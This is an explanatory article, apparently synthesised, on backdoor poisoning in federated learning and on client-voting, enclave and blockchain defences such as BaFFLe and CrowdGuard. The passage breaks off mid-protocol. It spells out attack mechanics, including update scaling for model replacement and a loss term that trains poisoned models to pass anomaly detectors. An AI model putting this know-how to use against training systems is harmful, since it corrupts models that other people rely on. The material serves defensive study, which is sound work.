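# Client validation and blockchain-recorded checks as defences in federated learning

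## Federated learning, backdoors and the choice of who checks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on the data of many parties without collecting that data in one place. The parties, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only an update, the resulting change to the model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The server combines the updates into a new version of the model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where the text people type and the photos they take would make good training data but are too private to upload.

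The privacy gain creates a security problem because the server never sees the training and so cannot tell directly whether a client trained honestly. A malicious client can craft an update that plants a backdoor, which makes the model give an attacker-chosen output on certain inputs and behave normally on all others. The server is the obvious candidate to check for backdoors, but researchers have also proposed giving the job to the clients, who test models on their private data and vote, or to the nodes of a blockchain, which score updates and keep a shared record of the result.

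### One training round

At the start of a round the server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data for a few passes, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the error on its examples. It then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with and sends the difference back. The server averages these differences and adds the average to the old model. If $G$ is the current model, $L_i$ the model that client $i$ ends with, and $n$ the number of clients in the round, the aggregated model is

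$$G' = G + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i, \qquad \text{where } U_i = L_i - G.$$

McMahan and colleagues' rule, FederatedAveraging (FedAvg), weights each client's update by its number of training examples, so a client with 200 examples counts twice as much as one with 100. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, still describes it as the most widely used rule. Security papers often write $\lambda/N$ in place of $1/n$, where $N$ is the number of all enrolled clients and $\lambda$, the global learning rate, sets how far the model moves in one round. The two versions agree when $\lambda = N/n$.

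Averaging dilutes an attacker's update. Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 2.00, and ten clients take part in the round. Nine are honest, and each sends an update of +0.02. The tenth wants the parameter at 3.00, so it trains its own copy to that value and sends +1.00. The updates add up to 1.18 and average 0.118, so the new parameter is 2.118. The attacker has moved the model about a tenth of the way, and honest training in later rounds will tend to pull it back. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes the same effect in full-sized networks, where the other participants' updates dilute the backdoor and the global model soon loses it.

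The attacker's remedy is multiplication. If the tenth client sends +10.00 instead of +1.00, the sum is 10.18, the average 1.018 and the new parameter 3.018. One client has put the model almost exactly where it wanted, against nine others. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this model replacement and derive the factor from the averaging rule. The attacker wants $G'$ to equal some backdoored model $X$. Setting $G' = X$ and solving for the attacker's own update $U_m$ gives

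$$U_m = \frac{N}{\lambda}(X - G) - \sum_{i \neq m} U_i \;\approx\; \frac{N}{\lambda}(X - G).$$

The approximation drops the honest updates, which is accurate only if they nearly cancel each other. They cancel best late in training, when the model has learned the patterns common to all clients and each honest update mostly reflects what is peculiar to one client's data. The experiments support this, as backdoors planted in very early rounds faded quickly, while those planted near convergence lasted. An attacker who does not know $N$ or $\lambda$ can raise the scaling factor each round and check the model's output on the backdoor inputs. Factors well below the value needed for full replacement also worked.

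However, enlarging an update makes it easier to detect. In the example, the malicious update is five hundred times the size of any other, and a server that can see it can shrink it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) studied this defence, in which the server shrinks every update above a maximum size. It also studied how an attacker can respond, by training the backdoor with changes small enough that the update stays under the limit even after enlargement. With a limit of 0.05, the attacker in the example could still push the parameter by 0.005 per round, which is slow, but clients may take part in many rounds.

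Later work has tended to treat the slow version as more likely. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement effective but less realistic than a backdoor that malicious clients build up over several rounds, though it adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade between attempts. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) found that scaling malicious weights by 5 or 10 made its attack only slightly more successful and lowered the model's accuracy, which does not fit well with the clean replacement that Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported. So a defence that has been shown to work only against one huge update has been tested on the attack that is easiest to spot for anyone who can inspect updates.

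### Backdoors and untargeted poisoning

Poisoning means manipulating training data or updates to corrupt the global model. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates two aims. Untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, degrades the model on all inputs until it is unusable. Targeted and backdoor poisoning change the output on only a small set of inputs. Untargeted poisoning is usually easy to notice because ordinary performance measures fall sharply.

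A backdoor attacker needs the model to keep performing well, since nobody would deploy a broken one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier to label cars as birds if the cars were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a vertically striped wall. They also trained a word predictor, like those in phone keyboards, to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". These are semantic backdoors, which are triggered by features that can occur in an unaltered input. A pixel-pattern backdoor, by contrast, works only if someone adds a mark to the image when the model is in use.

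Two numbers describe the outcome. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's inputs that it classifies as the attacker wants. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, write the latter, for a model $f$, a set $X^*$ of backdoor inputs and a target label $y_t$, as

$$\text{acc}^{\text{bd}}(f) = \frac{|\{x \in X^* : f(x) = y_t\}|}{|X^*|}.$$

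The definition is simple, but no defender can compute it, because only the attacker knows $X^*$.

The only measure left to the defender is main-task accuracy, which a backdoor hardly changes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. After one malicious client acted in one round, backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent and main-task accuracy was unaffected. Poisoning the client's training data without enlarging the update failed in the same setting. Over repeated rounds, an attacker using model replacement with 1 per cent of the clients did as well as one using only poisoned data with 20 per cent. In the word-prediction task, inserting ten backdoors at once reduced main-task accuracy by less than one per cent.

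An overall accuracy test misses this backdoor because it affects too few images. CIFAR-10 contains thirty pictures of green cars. Even if all thirty were in the test set of 10,000, a model that got every one of them wrong would lose 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, well within the drop that an honest round might cause. A test can catch the backdoor only if it measures accuracy in finer detail or happens to include enough data that the backdoor affects.

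### When honest clients disagree

Clients rarely have similar data. A phone holds what one person types, and a hospital sees the patients of one district. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), meaning that the clients' datasets follow different distributions and no single one is representative of the whole. McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining property of federated learning, together with the fact that some clients hold far more data than others. Researchers imitate it in experiments by dividing a standard dataset unevenly among clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Andreina and colleagues both split CIFAR-10 randomly using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.9, which gives one client many cars and few frogs, and another the reverse.

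This makes detection harder because honest updates then differ too. If the nine honest clients in the example had sent values scattered between −1.2 and +1.1 instead of a uniform +0.02, the attacker's unscaled +1.00 would have looked ordinary. A server that rejected every unusual update would also reject updates from clients with rare data, whose contribution is one of the reasons for using federated learning.

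An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and shapes the attack to pass it, can use this spread deliberately. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how by changing what the malicious client optimises during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}.$$

The first term measures errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so reducing it keeps accuracy high on both. The second measures how anomalous the model looks to the defender's detector, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The resulting models passed several plausible detectors, including one that compared the direction of each submitted model with that of the global model. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues still list non-IID data among the conditions that worsen poisoning and weaken robust aggregation, the family of averaging rules meant to withstand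 bad updates.

Uneven data also limit any client that validates the model. A client with no pictures of cars, for example, will not detect that the model misclassifies them.

### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Keeping data on the device does not fully protect it, because a model update can reveal it. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) describe a keyboard model with at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. Training changes a word's parameters only if the user has typed that word, so anyone who reads the update can list the recently typed words from its nonzero entries.

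The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates, so in secure aggregation the clients add masks that cancel out when the server adds everything up. Suppose three clients hold the updates 3, 5 and 1, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of the two adds and the other subtracts. The first and second clients agree on 40, the first and third on 70, and the second and third on 25. The first client sends 3 + 40 + 70, which wraps to 13. The second sends 5 − 40 + 25, which wraps to 90, and the third sends 1 − 70 − 25, which wraps to 6. Each figure looks random to the server, but their sum is 109, which wraps to 9, the true total of the updates.

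Real protocols are more complicated, mainly because phones drop out and leave masks that nothing cancels. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, clients give one another shares of their secrets so that the remaining clients can help the server remove a missing client's masks. A second mask protects a client whom the server wrongly reports as missing. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million numbers, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Scaling to more clients is harder, because every client shares a mask with every other. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later protocol, SecAgg+, in which each client exchanges masks with only a limited set of neighbours, which reduces the server's workload from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$.

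Secure aggregation also protects malicious clients. In the ten-client example, the server learns that the updates add up to 10.18 but cannot tell who sent the 10. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes their attack easier, and Andreina and colleagues note that it frees clients from accountability for what they contribute. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters under such a scheme, and aims to make backdoors detectable without giving up secure aggregation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had described anomaly detection inside the cryptographic protocol as a difficult open problem.

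They also claimed that with secure aggregation there is no way to detect that a sum includes a malicious model, which is too strong. The masks hide the individual updates, but the server has to send the aggregated model to clients in the next round, and anyone who receives it can test it. Andreina and colleagues based their defence on this.

Server-side filtering gives up the privacy of individual updates so that the server can inspect them. The server compares each unmasked update with the others or with the current model, then removes suspicious updates or reduces their influence before or during aggregation, for instance by capping their size or taking the median instead of the mean. This is the simplest arrangement to run because clients do no extra work and cast no votes. However, clients must trust the server to see their individual updates and to judge them, and honest updates must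 be similar enough for a malicious one to stand out. When they are not, filtering lowers accuracy even when nobody is attacking. In a word-prediction test without an attacker, Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw accuracy drop from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent when the median replaced the mean.

### A common record without a central keeper

When several parties share the checking, they need a record of who judged what that no single party can rewrite. A blockchain can provide this record. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the same US standards institute, describes a blockchain as a digital ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep in common. The ledger is append-only, meaning that nodes add entries but do not overwrite old ones. Each entry carries a digital signature that identifies who submitted it.

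The entries are stored in blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic hash of the one before it. A hash is a short value that a standard function computes from data, and it changes if the data change. Suppose one block holds the votes from training round 12 and the next holds those from round 13. If a node later alters a vote from round 12, the hash of that block changes and no longer matches the one stored in the round 13 block. The other nodes have their own copies, so they can see the mismatch at once.

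The nodes also need a consensus procedure for agreeing on what to add. Many exist, and the choice depends largely on who may take part. In a permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin, anyone can read and write without authorisation, so the procedure has to work among strangers. A permissioned blockchain admits only specific people or organisations, such as hospitals that train a model together, and can give them different rights. The members may already trust each other to some extent, but somebody must decide who gets in and who runs the network. Many blockchains can also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger that the nodes execute. A smart contract can count votes or apply a scoring rule without a central operator.

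Consensus on an entry does not prove that the entry is true. If a majority of nodes accept a wrong verdict on an update, the ledger will preserve that verdict with valid signatures. Recording also reduces privacy, because every node that keeps a copy of the ledger can read its contents, so a full update stored there is exposed to far more parties than one stored on a single server. Yaga and colleagues warn against changing a problem to fit the technology. Their warning applies here because a blockchain is worth using only if the participants have no party they would all trust to keep the record.

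### Four questions for every system

A validator is a client or blockchain node that checks an update or an aggregated model. Defences that rely on validators differ in four ways.

1. What do the validators check? Single updates can reveal which client misbehaved, but somebody must then see them. The aggregated model is compatible with secure aggregation, but a bad result does not point to a culprit.
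2. On whose data do they check it? Private client data are varied and largely unknown to the attacker, though any one client may lack the examples that would expose the backdoor. A public test set is the same for everybody, including the attacker.
3. Who decides? It may be the server after counting votes, a committee, or all nodes by consensus, and each arrangement fails at a different number of dishonest members.
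4. What goes on record? Some systems keep nothing beyond the accepted model. Others write votes, scores, fingerprints or whole updates to a ledger, which determines what anyone can prove after a backdoor has come to light.

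## Clients vote on the aggregated model (BaFFLe)

In BaFFLe, short for "Backdoor detection via Feedback-based Federated Learning", clients test the aggregated model on their private data and vote on whether to keep it. Andreina and colleagues designed it to work with secure aggregation, so validators never see another client's update. The server counts the votes, makes the decision, and keeps no record beyond the models it has accepted.

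Andreina and colleagues try to offset the attacker's secret knowledge of the trigger by testing the model on the other clients' data, which the attacker does not know. An attacker can tune a poisoned model until it behaves well on the attacker's own images, but cannot check how it behaves on everyone else's. If the backdoor also changes how the model handles ordinary images, some clients may notice, even if none of them has an image that triggers it.

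### The protocol

1. A training round runs as usual. The contributing clients train, and the server combines their updates into a new model $G^r$.
2. The server draws $n$ validators at random from all clients. The experiments use ten.
3. It sends each validator $G^r$ and a history of the last $\ell + 1$ accepted models. The number $\ell$ is the look-back window.
4. Each validator tests $G^r$ on its own data and returns 0 for "clean" or 1 for "poisoned".
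5. The server rejects $G^r$ if at least $q$ validators return 1. This number $q$ is the quorum threshold. The server can treat silence as acceptance, so that clients who drop out do not block training.
6. After a rejection the server discards $G^r$, and the next round starts again from $G^{r-1}$.

Validating the model this way adds an extra exchange of messages to each round. Andreina and colleagues avoid it by having the same clients validate and train. The ten clients chosen for round 51 first test the model from round 50. Those that find it clean start training on it at once and send their vote with their update. The drawback is that the verdict on round 50 arrives only during round 51. If the quorum rejects the model, the server discards it, and the clients that accepted it have trained on it for nothing.

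BaFFLe's main overhead is sending clients the history of accepted models. Each model is about 10 MB, so with a window of 20, a selected client downloads about 200 MB. Ordinary training would need about 20 MB to download one model and upload one update. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce the history to 20 MB. They also note that a client chosen twice within 20 rounds needs only the models accepted since its last turn. This helps when there are 100 clients and each is chosen about every tenth round. With 3,550 clients and ten places per round, each client is chosen about once in 355 rounds and has to download the whole history every time.

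### What each validator measures

A validator has no examples of the backdoor, so it looks for the backdoor's side effects. Andreina and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 that honest rounds changed each class's error rate only a little, while a newly planted backdoor raised it sharply for one or a few classes. Overall accuracy can hide this increase if the model improves on other classes.

The test therefore counts errors class by class, in two ways. For a labelled dataset $D$ and a class $y$, the source-focused error $\text{err}_D(f)^{y \to *}$ is the share of $D$ that belongs to $y$ but that model $f$ puts in some other class. The target-focused error $\text{err}_D(f)^{* \to y}$ is the share of $D$ that $f$ wrongly puts in $y$. A model that starts to take cars for birds has a higher source-focused error for cars and a higher target-focused error for birds. The validator compares the last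 accepted model $f$ with the new model $f'$ and computes the error variations

$$v^s(y) = \text{err}_D(f)^{y \to *} - \text{err}_D(f')^{y \to *}, \qquad v^t(y) = \text{err}_D(f)^{* \to y} - \text{err}_D(f')^{* \to y}.$$

A positive value means that the new model makes fewer errors of that kind. With ten classes, there are twenty such values, which the validator treats as the coordinates of a point. The validator also computes a point for each pair of successive models in the history. These $\ell$ earlier points show how much the model normally changes from round to round on this validator's data.

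The remaining question is whether the new point lies unusually far from the earlier ones. BaFFLe answers it with the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, apply the same measure to individual clients and set out the definition. Let $d(p,o)$ be the distance between two points, $k\text{-dist}(o)$ the distance from $o$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(p)$ the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $p$. Then

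$$\text{reach}_k(p,o) = \max\{k\text{-dist}(o),\, d(p,o)\},$$

$$\text{lrd}_k(p) = \left(\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{reach}_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}.$$

The first quantity is a distance with a lower limit, which keeps two very close points from distorting the result. The second, the local reachability density, is high where points crowd together. The factor is close to 1 when a point's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and it rises above 1 as the point becomes more isolated.

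BaFFLe sets $k$, the number of nearest neighbours, to half the look-back window, rounded up. The validator averages the factors of the most recent accepted updates, taking as many as a quarter of the window, rounded down. It votes to reject if the new point's factor exceeds that average. With a window of 20, the validator uses ten nearest neighbours and averages five earlier factors.

### An example with three classes

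Suppose a validator holds 100 images of cars, birds and frogs. The window is 4, so $k = 2$. The validator counts the following errors for the last accepted model and for two possible successors.

| Model | Cars missed | Birds missed | Frogs missed | Wrongly called car | Wrongly called bird | Wrongly called frog | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last accepted | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
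| Clean successor | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Poisoned successor | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 13 |

The poisoned model is only one percentage point less accurate than the last accepted one, because its gains on birds and frogs nearly offset its losses on cars. The error variations show the change more clearly. In percentage points and in column order, they are (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) for the clean successor and (−6, 4, 1, 2, −5, 2) for the poisoned one.

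Let the four earlier variations in the history be (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The straight-line distance between any two of these points is 2. Every density is therefore 1/2, every earlier factor is 1, and the threshold is 1.

The clean successor's two nearest neighbours are the second and third of these points, each 1.41 away. The lower limit raises both distances to 2, so the successor's density is also 1/2 and its factor is 1. This does not exceed the threshold, so the validator votes to accept. The poisoned successor has the same two nearest neighbours, but they are 8.72 and 9.06 away. The average distance is 8.89, so the density is 1/8.89 and the factor is (1/2) × 8.89, or about 4.4. This exceeds the threshold, so the validator votes to reject.

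The test has two weaknesses. First, it reacts to the size of a change, whether good or bad, so a model that suddenly recognised many more cars, perhaps because a client with unusual cars had contributed, could also fail. Second, it compares each model only with its predecessor. Once a backdoored model is accepted, it becomes the reference for the next round, and a backdoor that persists no longer registers as a change.

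### Setting the quorum

Malicious validators can vote to accept a poisoned model or to reject a clean one. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ validators are malicious and the honest ones never make mistakes. The $n - m$ honest votes must be enough to reject a poisoned model, so the quorum $q$ must satisfy $q \le n - m$. The $m$ malicious votes must not be enough to reject a clean one, so $q > m$. With ten validators, four of them malicious, a quorum of 5 or 6 satisfies both conditions.

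Honest validators do make mistakes, because some of them hold too little data of the relevant class. Andreina and colleagues allow for this with a share $\rho$, but they use the letter in two senses. In the derivation of the quorum, $\rho$ works as the share of honest validators who judge correctly, and the condition is

$$m + (1-\rho)(n-m) < q \le \rho(n-m).$$

In the discussion of adaptive attacks, $\rho$ is the share of honest validators who judge wrongly, and the condition becomes $(1-\rho)(n-m) > m$. If half the honest validators err, the first condition allows no malicious validators, while the second allows any number below 3.33. If 40 per cent err, the limit is 1.67 under the first condition and 3.75 under the second.

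The discrepancy disappears if missed attacks and false alarms have separate rates. Let $e_{\text{miss}}$ be the share of honest validators who accept a poisoned model, and $e_{\text{false}}$ the share who reject a clean one. Catching the poisoned model requires

$$(1 - e_{\text{miss}})(n-m) \ge q,$$

and keeping the clean one requires

$$m + e_{\text{false}}(n-m) < q.$$

A quorum can meet both conditions only if

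$$m < \frac{n\,(1 - e_{\text{miss}} - e_{\text{false}})}{2 - e_{\text{miss}} - e_{\text{false}}}.$$

The first of the two published conditions sets both error rates equal. The second sets $e_{\text{false}}$ to zero, so it holds only if honest validators sometimes miss attacks but never raise a false alarm. False alarms occur in the experiments, so the tolerance of 3.33 is too high.

It overstates how many malicious validators can be tolerated, even without false alarms, because votes come in whole numbers. With three malicious validators among ten, the quorum has to be at least 4. If half of the seven honest validators miss the attack on average, the others cast an average of 3.5 votes, which is below the quorum. At that miss rate, ten validators can tolerate at most two malicious ones, with a quorum of 3 or 4.

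For the quorum of 5 that Andreina and colleagues use by default, the margins for ten validators are as follows.

| Malicious validators | Honest validators | Honest validators who may miss a poisoned model | Honest validators who may reject a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The scheme fails with five malicious validators, since they can reject every clean model by themselves. A higher quorum tolerates more wrong votes against a clean model but fewer wrong votes for a poisoned one. With a quorum of 7, a clean model is still accepted despite up to six votes against it, but a poisoned model is rejected only if no more than three validators, malicious or mistaken, vote to accept it. The chance that a random draw includes enough malicious validators to defeat the scheme depends on their share of all clients.

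### What the experiments found

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe by training ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on each of two datasets. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with 731,668 training images, among 3,550. Ten clients contributed in each round. A single malicious client attacked by model replacement. The backdoor made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds on CIFAR-10, and label an entire class as a different one on FEMNIST. No validator held backdoor images. All validators ran the test as instructed, so the results do not include the effect of lying voters.

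In the main experiment, the attacker targeted a model that had reached over 90 per cent accuracy after 10,000 clean rounds. Andreina and colleagues compared a vote among ten clients with a test the server ran alone on its own data. They also varied the server's share of the data, from 1 to 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and less on FEMNIST. The table gives the range over three such splits at a quorum of 5.

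| Window | Who validates | CIFAR-10: clean models rejected | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | FEMNIST: clean models rejected | FEMNIST: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clients | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | Server | 16.4–19.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | Clients | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | Server | 11.4–19.3% | 0% | 0–17.9% | 0% |
| 30 | Clients | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |
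| 30 | Server | 2.1–16.8% | 0–40% | 1–22% | 0% |

With a window of 20, the clients caught every attack and raised far fewer false alarms than the server. The amount of data does not explain the difference. When the server held 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the average client held 450, yet the server rejected 11.4 per cent of clean models and the clients 2.1 per cent. But the server reached its verdict alone, whereas five of the ten clients had to agree before a model was rejected. Requiring agreement would reduce false alarms even if all ten had similar data. The experiment therefore shows that voting helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the variety of the clients' data. When the server voted alongside the clients, false alarms on CIFAR-10 stayed between 2.9 and 4.3 per cent.

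The choice of window is more worrying. With a window of 10, no configuration detected any attack on FEMNIST, although the attack mislabelled an entire class. Andreina and colleagues conclude that the window was too short. At that length the threshold averages only two earlier factors. With a window of 30, the clients missed between a fifth and three fifths of the attacks on CIFAR-10, possibly because a longer history contains more small outliers, which make a new one less conspicuous. Only a window of 20 worked on both datasets, and Andreina and colleagues chose it after seeing these results. An operator with a different dataset would have to find the right window without knowing what attacks to tune it on.

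The results were less sensitive to the quorum. On CIFAR-10, the defence missed almost no attacks at any quorum of 7 or below, and Andreina and colleagues recommend 5 to 7. On FEMNIST, every quorum from 3 to 9 gave perfect results because all the validators noticed the attack. That attack was easier to detect, since any client with images of the mislabelled class could see the errors directly. The CIFAR-10 backdoor is a harder test because it affects only some cars.

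The samples were small. Andreina and colleagues repeated each three-attack run five times, so the miss rate of zero is based on at most fifteen attacks. A detector that misses 18 per cent of attacks would still catch all fifteen about one time in twenty. The false-positive rate of 2.9 per cent corresponds to roughly four out of 140 clean models.

A second experiment trained the models from scratch and switched the defence on at about round 530, after attacks at rounds 100 and 300. Those early backdoors faded within a round on CIFAR-10 and more slowly on FEMNIST. The attacker struck roughly a dozen more times on each dataset after activation, and the defence missed one attack, on FEMNIST. Andreina and colleagues take this as evidence that BaFFLe does not depend on a clean start. However, the last early attack came more than 200 rounds before activation, so the 20 or so models that BaFFLe first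 used as its reference were probably clean. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when an attacker poisons those reference models. Andreina and colleagues also did not test backdoors that malicious clients build up slowly over many rounds.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, claims that BaFFLe needs trigger data to activate the backdoor and does not work with non-IID data. Neither claim fits these experiments, in which the validators had no trigger data and the clients' datasets were uneven. But the experiments used only one degree of unevenness, so they don't show how the vote would turn out if each client held just one or two classes and most validators had no examples of the affected class.

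### Attackers who prepare for the test

An adaptive attacker can run BaFFLe's test before submitting an update. In the version Andreina and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, the attacker knew the window and the quorum, and trained the model to misclassify only the backdoor images in its own dataset. They counted the attack as adaptive if the resulting model stayed below the rejection threshold on the attacker's data.

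Andreina and colleagues write that BaFFLe detects between 95 and 100 per cent of these attacks. In their detailed results, it detected all of them when the clients and the server both voted. When only the clients voted, it detected 88.9 per cent if the clients held 90 per cent of the data, and all of them in the other two divisions. The average over the three divisions was 96.3 per cent, which may be where the claim comes from. When only the server voted, BaFFLe missed a third of the adaptive attacks in two of the three divisions.

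When clients held 99 per cent of the data, client-only validation missed 11.1 per cent of the ordinary attacks and none of the adaptive ones. Chance is the only sensible explanation for this difference. These percentages probably rest on very few attacks, since 11.1 per cent is one in nine, so the results cannot show whether adapting to the test helps the attacker.

Most adaptive attacks drew five or more votes for rejection, and Andreina and colleagues take five mistaken validators out of ten as the worst case. The other five can just meet a quorum of 5, provided that every validator is honest. If a malicious client replaced one of those five, the poisoned model would pass. Andreina and colleagues derive a tolerance of three malicious validators from the same worst case, but that would need a lower quorum, which would mean more false alarms.

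Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) later tested BaFFLe in *CrowdGuard*, using CIFAR-10 and constrain-and-scale, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method of training with an anomaly penalty. They gave BaFFLe 30 attack-free rounds to build up its history, but the backdoor still reached 80 per cent accuracy, as high as in a separate experiment of theirs with no defence. Rieger and colleagues blame BaFFLe's reliance on the model's final predictions, which any attacker will try to keep inconspicuous. They inspect the hidden layers instead.

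They were promoting a rival system, and their test began at round 100, when the model was less mature than in most of the original experiments. A less mature model's error rates change a lot from round to round, which can make an attack harder to detect. Even so, the result weakens the argument that clients are protected well enough because the attacker doesn't know other clients' data. Zhang and colleagues repeated the objection in 2025, arguing that a careful attacker can make a poisoned model perform as well on validation data as an unpoisoned one.

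### False alarms and lost rounds

At a false-positive rate of 2.9 per cent, most of BaFFLe's rejections can still be false alarms, because clean rounds usually far outnumber poisoned ones. If an attacker poisons ten of 1,000 training rounds, BaFFLe would wrongly reject about 29 of the 990 clean models. Even if it also caught all ten poisoned models, about three-quarters of its 39 rejections would be false. When the server validated alone, the false-positive rate in one of the divisions was 13.6 per cent, which would mean rejecting about 135 clean models.

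Losing 29 rounds in 1,000 matters little, and an operator may well accept it to stop ten backdoors. The alarms are less useful, because a rejection is only weak evidence of an attack.

Lying validators can make the server reject many more clean models. If ten honest validators err independently, a false-positive rate of 2.9 per cent at a quorum of 5 means that each wrongly rejects a clean model about 19 per cent of the time. If three of the ten are malicious and always vote to reject, two mistaken votes among the seven honest validators are enough to reject a clean model, and the server discards about 41 per cent of them. Raising the quorum to 7 lowers this to 3 per cent, but then all seven honest validators have to recognise a poisoned model to stop it. Real validators judge the same model, so their mistakes are not fully independent and the exact figures would differ.

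A rejection also does not identify the attacker. Ten clients contributed, and the server may have seen only the sum of their updates. All ten lose their work, even if nine did nothing wrong, and the attacker can try again the next time the server selects it. The server knows who took part, so a client that attacked every time would eventually stand out because its rounds kept being rejected. One that attacked occasionally would be hard to distinguish from an honest client that happened to be selected for rejected rounds. Rieger and colleagues consider it a general disadvantage of such defences that they cannot exclude the attacker and so have to succeed every time.

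An attacker who only wants to stop the training can succeed even if the poisoning is always detected. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) points out that if every round contains a poisoned update, every aggregated model is rejected and training makes no progress. A minority of clients can block most rounds. With 100 clients and ten contributors per round, ten malicious clients would place at least one attacker in 67 per cent of rounds, and twenty would do so in about 90 per cent. A perfect detector would discard all of those rounds. Removing only the poisoned updates would preserve the honest contributors' work, but it requires checking each update individually.

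## Clients inspect every update inside protected hardware (CrowdGuard)

CrowdGuard lets clients judge each update separately, so that the server can remove the poisoned ones and keep the rest. Rieger and colleagues presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2024. Each client receives all the other clients' trained models, tests them on its own data and returns one vote per model. The tests run in a protected area of the client's processor, so the client cannot read the models. The server combines the votes in its own protected area and keeps no ledger.

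### Why look inside the model

A server working alone can only look for outliers among the parameters it receives, which is unreliable when clients hold different data. A test set would help, but Rieger and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume the server has one, since giving it data would defeat the purpose of federated learning.

Earlier defences, including BaFFLe, used clients' data only to test a model's final predictions, which attackers try to make look normal.

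CrowdGuard therefore examines the steps before the prediction. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives. Only the last layer produces the prediction, so two models can both label an image "car" but have quite different numbers in their hidden layers. Rieger and colleagues argue that a model cannot learn a backdoor without changing some of its neurons, and that the change is detectable even when the model processes images without the trigger. They support this claim with experiments but do not prove it.

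Someone has to see the individual models to test them, which puts the training data at risk. Known attacks can work out from a model whether a particular record was in its training data, or even reconstruct whole inputs. If 20 clients exchanged their models for testing, 19 other participants could attack each one. An earlier scheme by Zhao and colleagues, which also had clients test individual models, first added random noise to them. The noise changes the behaviour that the clients are trying to measure, and its level is hard to choose because too little leaves the data exposed and too much spoils the test.

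### Enclaves and attestation

Rieger and colleagues instead use trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor. A program running in one is called an enclave. The processor shields the enclave's memory, for example by encrypting it, so the machine's owner cannot read it even with full control of the operating system. Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV both provide such environments.

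Attestation lets a remote machine check what program an enclave is running before sending it anything confidential. In broad terms, the processor computes a hash of the enclave's code and signs it with a key built into the chip. The signature shows that the enclave is genuine, and the hash shows whether it runs the agreed program. If a hospital altered the validation program to save incoming models to disk, the hash would no longer match and the server would not send the enclave any models.

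A round of CrowdGuard then runs as follows.

1. Each client starts its enclave and loads its private data into it.
2. The server attests the clients' enclaves, and the clients attest the server's. The second check matters because a server with altered code could send made-up models for validation and use the votes to learn about the clients' data.
3. Each client trains a model, inside or outside the enclave, and sends it in encrypted form to the server's enclave.
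4. The server's enclave sends all the models to all the clients' enclaves.
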